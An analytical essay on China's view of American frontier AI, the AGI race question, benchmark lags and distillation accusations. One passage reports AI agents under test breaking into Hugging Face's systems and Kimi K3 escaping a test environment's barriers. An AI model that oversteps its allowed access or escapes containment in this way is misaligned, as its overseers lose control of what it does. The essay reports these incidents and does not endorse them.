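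*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, likened Mythos to a nuclear weapon that China could not leave in American hands alone. He feared "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems for weaknesses while China saw nothing in return. He said nuclear powers had avoided war because they deterred each other, so China needed an equivalent. He took Washington's June restrictions on foreign access to Fable 5, a less powerful relative of Mythos, as proof that America wanted a monopoly.

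The nuclear analogy has a weak point. An enemy can know all about a missile and still fear it, but a secret software flaw loses its value once the other side finds and repairs it. Zhou could reply that the deterrent is the ability to keep finding new flaws, but a government would struggle to demonstrate that ability without using up some of the flaws it had found.

On 24 June Zhou unveiled Tulongfeng, which searches for flaws, and a companion system for defence. He called Tulongfeng China's version of Mythos. According to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability, but did not say how he had measured this. His company tries to make up the difference by combining models with security expertise and automated tools. The company claimed to have found 3,432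 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. Reuters could not verify the figures.

Zhou sells security software and sits on a national advisory body that cannot make policy, so his speech is weak evidence of what the leadership thinks. But his product matters to the state. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, which gives officials early knowledge of weaknesses they could repair or exploit.

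Officials were worried too, according to Bloomberg's sources in August. They saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for ordinary purposes. They were drafting responses in case Washington punished Chinese developers, but were not preparing immediate action against American ones. These accounts are second-hand, and the sources may have wanted to send a message before the summit. On 13 September, Chen Yixin made the concern public in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China, as Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

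Chen cited Mythos as a new example of dangers he had already been warning about. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* describes an earlier article in which Chen warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change what people believe. He also called online rumours the most prevalent hazard. His 2026 article still put threats to the Party's political security first, ahead of hacking.

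The measures that followed Mythos were modest, and some had other causes:

- On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned against relay services, intermediaries through which Chinese users reach foreign models. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) lists data leaks and unauthorised transfers abroad among its concerns. Sinocism's *AI Transfer Stations*, a translation of the notice, shows that it covered services selling access to Chinese models as well.
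- In July the industry ministry reported security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Dima (2026), in *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*.
- By August officials had discussed with Alibaba and other Chinese developers how to reduce the dangers of their own stronger models. Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed wider or narrower access to future models according to their risk.
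- In October the government proposed limits on exports of advanced AI.

The Yuyuantantian proposal resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos. The account often signals official thinking, so at least some people in government may think it reasonable to withhold a dangerous model, even though others complain that America withholds its own.

### What military writers take from American AI

Chinese military researchers took AlphaGo seriously from the start. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for CNAS, describes how the PLA held seminars on the Go matches. PLA strategists saw the matches as evidence that a machine could plan in something as complicated as a war. They also studied the Pentagon's own projects closely and feared that the American military would pull ahead. Josh Baughman of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, found in *China's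 ChatGPT War* (2023) that after ChatGPT appeared, Chinese military newspapers suggested using such models in command decisions, hacking and propaganda. The writers also doubted whether commanders could trust the models' answers.

Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a later study for CSET, suggests that these doubts were common. It reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found experts worried about poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. Officers and engineers write such articles partly to win funding for solutions, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the problems. The articles are still useful evidence that the PLA has reservations about its own slogans on intelligent warfare.

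In April 2026 Chen Yixin wrote in the Party journal Qiushi that AI had helped to combine intelligence, recognise targets and support decisions in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). Trivium thinks the war is making Beijing more eager for military AI. Chen heads a civilian spy service, however, and the PLA's own assessment of American performance is probably secret.

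### American accidents and calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The episode reflected rather well on Chinese developers. Hugging Face said it had used Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because more restricted American models were less helpful, according to Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*. Chinese developers lost this advantage in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

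Chinese officials' view of the break-in is less clear. Xi said in Shanghai on 17 July that AI must always remain under human control, but according to OpenAI's report, the company did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Chen's September article listed six groups of risks, none of which was an American laboratory losing control of its agents. A day later the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its safety framework, which makes loss of control a core risk and places particular emphasis on agents. The incidents may have influenced that emphasis, but the framework had included loss of control since 2024.

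*China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, in The Business Times, noted that Chen's article also did not address the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development. Amodei had published his only a day earlier, so the omission may simply be due to the magazine's deadline. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom Dima quotes, sees a wider pattern of China treating AI safety as a contest with adversaries. That description fits Chen well but fits the Cyberspace Administration less well, because losing control of an AI agent would be dangerous whoever had built it.

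Amodei had proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, which excluded China. His record on chips also made Chinese engineers suspicious. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a popular post on 13 September that he expected AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. But he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he thought should be open and cheap for everyone. Irene Zhang translated the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). The post is one engineer's opinion, but it shows how a person can fear the technology and still see an American call for restraint as an attempt to protect a lead.

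### Is the American approach an expensive mistake?

Some of China's best-known AI scientists doubt that large language models, however big, will lead to general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, made his case in a 2017 essay comparing a parrot and a crow. The parrot repeats what it has heard many times, while the crow works out from a few observations of traffic that cars can crack nuts and that it can collect the pieces when the lights stop the cars. The crow does this with a tiny brain that uses very little energy. Zhu wants AI to learn like the crow, from little data and with goals and an understanding of cause and effect. In 2020, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University and two colleagues argued for a "third generation" of AI that would combine learning from data with explicit knowledge, partly because systems that learn only from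 data are easy to fool and hard to explain.

Some Chinese experts may argue that chips matter less than Americans think because China is short of them. That suspicion is fairer for Chen Hong, who recently claimed that competition depends on algorithms and efficiency as well as chips, than for Zhu or Zhang, who both published before the export controls of October 2022. Li Guojie, a veteran computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, falls somewhere in between. In early 2025 he argued that DeepSeek's success should make people question the belief that more computing power reliably brings more intelligence, and the vast American spending based on that belief.

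Comments by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, weaken that argument. He told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Tang Jie has also built his company around large language models. The people who train China's best models therefore mostly share the American view of what works, while many of the sceptics run state-backed institutes that pursue other methods and compete for public funds.

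William Hannas and colleagues at CSET took the sceptics seriously in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025). They warned that Western companies relied so heavily on one method that they could be badly placed if it failed, while China was also funding alternatives such as brain-inspired AI. Mythos has made that failure look less likely. According to Anthropic, some of its hacking skill came from general improvements to the model rather than special training, as believers in larger models would expect. Zhu could still answer that a model can learn to find flaws in code from plenty of text, while the crow in his example had no text to learn from.

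## Is China racing to build AGI?

Much American policy assumes that China is racing to build AGI. China wants to lead the world in AI, but a government can want that without trying to build the first human-level AI. If Beijing were racing for AGI, it would probably declare it a goal, with a date or a responsible agency. It would concentrate money and computing power on a few projects and keep their results secret. It would also accept dangers it normally avoids to be first. By these tests the American government is not clearly racing either, since its Action Plan never mentions AGI and companies supply most of the money. Several American companies plainly are racing, so the question has to be answered separately for Chinese companies and the Chinese state.

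### One term with two meanings

The dispute centres on the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence. *Tongyong* means general or in common use, and officials contrast it with *zhuanyong*, which means for a special purpose. The whole term can therefore mean either AGI or a model that handles many kinds of task, as ChatGPT does. Translating it as "AGI" can make an industrial policy sound like a race to build AGI.

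The best-known example is a sentence from the Politburo's April 2023 meeting on the economy. Heide quotes the original Chinese in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*: 要重视通用人工智能发展,营造创新生态,重视防范风险. A literal translation is that China must attach importance to the development of *tongyong* AI, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to guarding against risks.

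Many readers took this to mean AGI. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used that term and described it as a more powerful version of current AI. Economic Daily, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation, which suggests something more capable than a chatbot.

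Judging by the rest of the evidence, the Politburo was probably thinking of ChatGPT and whatever might follow it. A Chinese brokerage's note on the meeting, *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023), explained AGI as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. It argued that AGI was needed to link up devices and companies, and pointed investors to smart cars, home appliances and care for the elderly. Those recommendations suggest that the brokerage did not expect AGI to outthink humanity. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate staged by an anonymous author in early 2025, a People's Daily article a couple of months after the meeting contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and called the general kind early-stage. Party newspapers often explain new official phrases in this way. Whichever kind of AI the Politburo meant, the phrase "attach importance to" sets no goal.

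The same characters can mean AGI elsewhere. They appear in the name of Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which aims to build agents with core human cognitive abilities, and in the 15th Five-Year Plan's clause on exploring development paths. In the DigiChina forum, the writer Johanna Costigan translated the plan's use of them as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo chose "AGI". Triolo's translation seems better here because, as AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes, the plan separately promotes general-purpose large models alongside industry-specific ones. Chinese companies also already sell general-purpose models, so officials would have little reason to explore paths towards them.

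### What the documents commit the state to

Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls that clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The 2017 plan had used the same characters in a passage on mathematical models and theory, so the claim holds only if they did not mean AGI there. Trivium also reads "explore" as a hedge, perhaps because Beijing doubts that making current models larger is the only route to AGI. Costigan notes that the Government Work Report of March 2026, which sets priorities for the year, did not mention AGI. Since AGI appears in the five-year plan but not in the priorities for the year, it is probably a distant goal. AI Plus has no target for AGI either.

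Local governments have been more explicit. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI. According to Heide, the measures included subsidised computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, a data partnership with nine initial members, and research on reasoning and on alternatives to current methods. The city also wanted research on aligning models with human intentions, a central concern of Western safety researchers. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme covering five branches of general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

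These plans show official interest, but they spread money widely. Anhui's national competition drew more than 300 teams, whose projects could win subsidies if they settled in the province. The industry ministry included general AI in a funding round that also covered humanoid robots and the metaverse. The general AI projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, according to ChinaTalk.

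### What the companies want

Several founders of Chinese laboratories have said explicitly that they are pursuing AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie of Z.AI spoke of planning for AGI based on large models and aiming to lead the world. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was more skeptical, saying that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that no one yet knew how to get there.

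Founders also say such things to attract investors and staff. That explanation is weaker for Liang, because at the time his hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek, which had no outside investors.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a commercial reason for pursuing AGI in early 2025. He said wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. That September he described three stages leading to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. It would produce "super scientists" and "super engineers", according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*.

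On 22 September 2026 Wu announced that Alibaba plans to train a model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). Alibaba's press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), gives that size for the Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series, which will follow Qwen 4, which is now in training. Alibaba also wants to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors.

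The model's size is a weaker sign of ambition than it seems, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If a 10-trillion-parameter model used 5 per cent of its weights per token and Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations by the usual rule of thumb, just above the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. If the model used all its weights, the run would take twenty times as many operations. For now the model is only a plan, and Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

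Alibaba's account of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, is more concrete. The company says its Qwen3.8-Max model ran 33 automated cycles of experiments and corrections over a month, and that the updated model scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking, up from 40. Only Alibaba has vouched for these results, and a gain from better tuning doesn't mean the process can continue indefinitely. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Z.AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In the same post, jacquesthibs gives the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence as a personal view. Wu's speeches suggest that Alibaba, at least, is an exception.

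### Money and computing power

American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones, though the figures measure different things. The totals for the four American companies come from a Financial Times count made after first-quarter results, which Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. Alibaba's figure comes from the company itself (Alibaba, 2025), and the Bank of China's comes from ChinaTalk. The other two come from enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek report on a New York Times investigation.

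| Who | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, 2025 | About $410 billion | All capital spending, including some unrelated to AI |
| The same four, 2026 | About $725 billion | Capital spending planned as of the first quarter |
| Alibaba, three years from 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) | Planned AI infrastructure; Alibaba intends to exceed it |
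| Private investors in American AI, 2025 | $285 billion | Funding, which partly overlaps with capital spending |
| Chinese state-guided funds, 2000–2023 | Over $184 billion | Economists' estimate of investment in AI companies |
| Bank of China, five years from 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | Loans, equity, insurance and other finance for the whole AI industry |

Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year. The four American companies spent an average of about $103 billion each in 2025, nearly six times Alibaba's annual average, and their 2026 plans come to about ten times Alibaba's average. The Bank of China's programme averages $28 billion a year, but it also covers robots, new materials and drones, and state banks would rather make safe loans than fund speculative research.

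Low spending may mean that Chinese investors and officials doubt AGI is near, or that they can't buy the chips. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate says that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if export controls allowed it. The sceptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres. Scattered chips are little use for one large training run because they have to exchange results constantly. A state racing for AGI could have gathered more of them in one place, even under the controls. The sceptic is right that spending depends on belief in AGI as well as chip supply, though China's chips in 2024 varied widely in quality.

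### Secrecy and risk

Chinese developers have been less secretive than their American rivals. They regularly publish model weights and describe their methods, which would make little sense if they were part of a state project to gain a decisive lead in secret. A hidden project might also exist, but it would need many scarce chips and probably researchers whose absence colleagues would notice. The export limits proposed in October 2026 could make Chinese AI more closed, but they would not by themselves show that China is racing to build AGI, since governments also restrict exports of technology unrelated to AGI.

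Beijing has been willing to delay products for the sake of control. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and approve a public release. The delay shows caution about what chatbots tell the public, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because the rules exempt laboratory research. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, has said China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", though he may have said this partly to reassure foreigners.

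Chinese officials do not want to slow down, either. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported that some engineers in leading Chinese laboratories saw an existential threat as distant, partly because they believed they were months or more behind the Americans. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* found that policymakers mostly treat AI as powerful but governable. In November 2026, however, the Party journal Qiushi warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article did not call for a slowdown, but it is evidence that at least some senior Party figures take the possibility of such AI seriously.

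### Does the state share the companies' goal?

Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, makes the fullest argument that China is racing to build AGI. Johnson thinks the Party wants both AGI and wide practical use of AI, and he rejects the usual choice between them. In his view, wide use brings growth and legitimacy, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. As evidence, he cites Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones", the ministries' backing for Zhu's institute, the local plans and a general AI software centre that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024.

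In a study of AI in Wuhan, CSET wrote that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI and that the Chinese government shares DeepSeek's goal of building it. CSET had earlier reviewed Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 and found mostly routine applications, but also a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI. Those papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists were interested in AGI before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo wanted.

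Johnson is right that a government can pursue both aims, but he often treats any support for general-purpose models as support for AGI. For instance, he concludes that AI Plus "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but none of the passages he quotes from it contains the disputed term.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued the opposite in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, that the leadership had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan Project. They said the state wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, and that the real race was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. The five-year plan, which appeared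 six months later, weakens their case slightly because its clause probably does refer to AGI, though it sets no target. Their argument is also consistent with a government that doubts AGI is near but funds research in case it is wrong.

Costigan and Charles Sun describe something in between. Costigan thinks Beijing regards AGI as worth researching but does not want companies to pursue it at the expense of everything else. Sun describes a state that steers by price, which is compatible with Costigan's view because companies still choose which models to build. Some observers think Beijing would take over if AGI looked close. Neither Costigan nor Sun makes that prediction, and the evidence for it is mostly precedent. According to enikos.gr, Xi said during a February 2026 visit to a technology park near Beijing that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings.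 Chinese leaders say this about many technologies, but they have also concentrated resources in this way, most famously on nuclear weapons and satellites.

The evidence through late 2026 best fits Costigan's account. Several leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state helps them while putting most of its own effort into getting AI used. Chinese documents and budgets do not yet show the priority and urgency that would justify calling this a national race.

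### What would settle it

A national AGI target with a date and a lead agency would settle most of the dispute. The March 2027 Government Work Report will be an early chance to see whether AGI has become an immediate priority. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a sudden concentration of resources together with a change in public tone. For example, officials might move chips from local data centres to one or two developers, or pay for a single enormous training run, and leading researchers might stop publishing at the same time. Any one of these signs could have another cause, but several together would be hard to explain without a race. The five-year plan, for instance, already pools computing power to reduce waste.

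Internal Party papers could show what Xi believes, if any ever leaked. Otherwise, the most informative test will be how China uses a much larger supply of chips. While chips are scarce, a government that doubts AGI looks much like one that wants it but lacks the chips to build it. If the supply grew several times over, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would have the better case if officials still sent most of the new chips to factories, hospitals and ministries, and Johnson would have the better case if most went into one training cluster.

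## How far behind are Chinese models, and how much do they copy?

How close Chinese developers are to the frontier matters whether or not Beijing wants AGI. Most estimates from 2026 put their best models four to eight months behind the best American ones. American officials say copying explains much of that closeness. There is good evidence that Chinese companies have copied, but much less evidence about how many months it has saved them.

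### Turning scores into months

Testers measure the lag by giving many models the same tasks, putting the results on one scale, and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

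If the best American score rises by 15 points a year, a Chinese model 5 points behind has a lag of a third of a year, or four months. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, which would make the lag slightly longer.

Comparing release dates avoids assuming that progress is steady. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Both scores are inexact. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, and the frontier takes almost nine months to gain 11 points. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but a one-month difference between two estimates is still too small to mean much.

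From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch's index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In a newer comparison by Epoch AI (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026.

Those last two numbers look inconsistent, since 8 points at 15 points a year is more than six months. This is probably because the frontier has recently risen faster than its trend, so a rival can be many points behind but only a few months late. The commentator thezvi makes the same point about Moonshot's next model in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the lag is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now".

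### What government testers found

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and assumes that the chance of model *i* solving task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI works out all the abilities and difficulties together from the record of which models solved what. On the scale it publishes, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten.

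CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months older.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the private test is better evidence of general ability. CAISI is part of a government that wants America to lead, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and reproduced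 one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up.

DeepSeek has caught up more on price than on performance. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on both. The later V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Two months later, Z.AI did better than DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, lags of about six and four months. Z.AI had claimed that its model fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

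Britain's AI Security Institute tested both Chinese models on hacking alone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute used two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older.
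- In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

The headline range therefore makes DeepSeek look slightly better than it is. But the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, and it calls the network results weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests.

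Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, improved on GLM-5.2 but trailed well behind the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did in about 20 cases. The assessment does not give the lag in months.

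Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models on Epoch's separate index of hacking ability. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party gives a more alarming assessment. It cites an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as hacking. Both findings may be right, because a model can be exceptionally good at building exploits and weaker at the rest of an attack.

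| Tester | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months, from release dates |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months, from release dates |
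| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch's four-month figure measures the gap between open and closed models, not between Chinese and American ones. It is still a fair guide to how far behind Chinese models are, because the best open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, but it leaves out any Chinese model whose developer keeps the weights private.

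Unreleased models are a bigger problem for measuring the gap. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek is based on publicly available models. Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 80 per cent on PortBench, while the publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GLM-5.2 scored 42. Public comparisons understate China's lag when an American company holds back a finished model, and would overstate it if a Chinese company did the same.

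Developers also choose tests that flatter their models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, which suggests it was almost level with the frontier. But Thezvi thinks it was at least four months behind and probably six, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, using far more tokens than its rivals typically did.

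Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 per cent, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (October 2026). The figure comes from LiveBench, a public test on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Such a small difference in scores may mean little, and it does not measure how far behind Chinese models are in time. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 on CAISI's mathematics tests but fell far behind on harder, unfamiliar work.

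The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American companies had released better models. A comparison made in the week of a Chinese launch would have found an unusually short lag.

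A reasonable single estimate is that Chinese models are about six months behind US models in general ability in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a figure of six and a half months. The gap is probably larger on long, unfamiliar tasks and smaller for the best Chinese model at some kinds of hacking.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. A developer that wants to learn from a competitor's model can do it in four steps:

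1. It collects questions covering the skills it wants, such as proofs, programming jobs or tasks that require a web browser.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. If the owner forbids this or limits each customer's use, it spreads the questions over many accounts.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in ordinary training.

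The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, and then reward the student for high marks.

DeepSeek tested distillation using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. The Alibaba model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8 per cent. The same model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without a teacher. Distillation worked much better for a model of that size and needed far less computing.

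A competitor gets less than DeepSeek did in that experiment, because OpenAI and others usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, while DeepSeek could use R1's in full. The student model also has to be capable already. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style and at first impressed human raters, but improved little on tasks the copied answers did not cover.

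Distillation does not give a developer the teacher model's weights, its training data or the chips to run it. A student model seldom surpasses its teacher by imitation alone, though its developer can improve it further by other methods. Distillation also does not copy safeguards that run outside the teacher, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

### The charges and the replies

OpenAI told the House Select Committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models, and that people linked to DeepSeek had hidden where their requests came from. Later that month, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a count quoted in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax,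 a Shanghai developer, 3.4 million to Moonshot, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In April the White House officially accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. In a memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Trump's science adviser argued that distillation lets foreign companies sell products that look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

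Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to know about false accounts because they can see their own customer records. But outsiders cannot check those records, and both companies compete with the ones they accuse and favour tighter controls on China. The agencies' statement supports the accusations, but how strongly depends on whether the agencies had evidence beyond what the companies gave them.

China's Commerce Ministry answered the September charges by accusing Washington of seeking a monopoly. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that several Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. DeepSeek gave the most specific reply, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained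 many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

That admission weakens a popular piece of evidence. The America First Policy Institute notes that DeepSeek's model often told users it was ChatGPT, and takes this as a sign of how much OpenAI material the model had trained on. But a model could learn to do this from ordinary web pages, which had included many of ChatGPT's answers since 2023.

### How much does copying explain?

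Nobody has published a measurement of how many months distillation has saved Chinese developers, but the size of the campaigns gives a rough idea of what it could have done. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion tokens, about 0.5 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. That is too little text to replace the first, general stage of training, which gives a model most of its knowledge.

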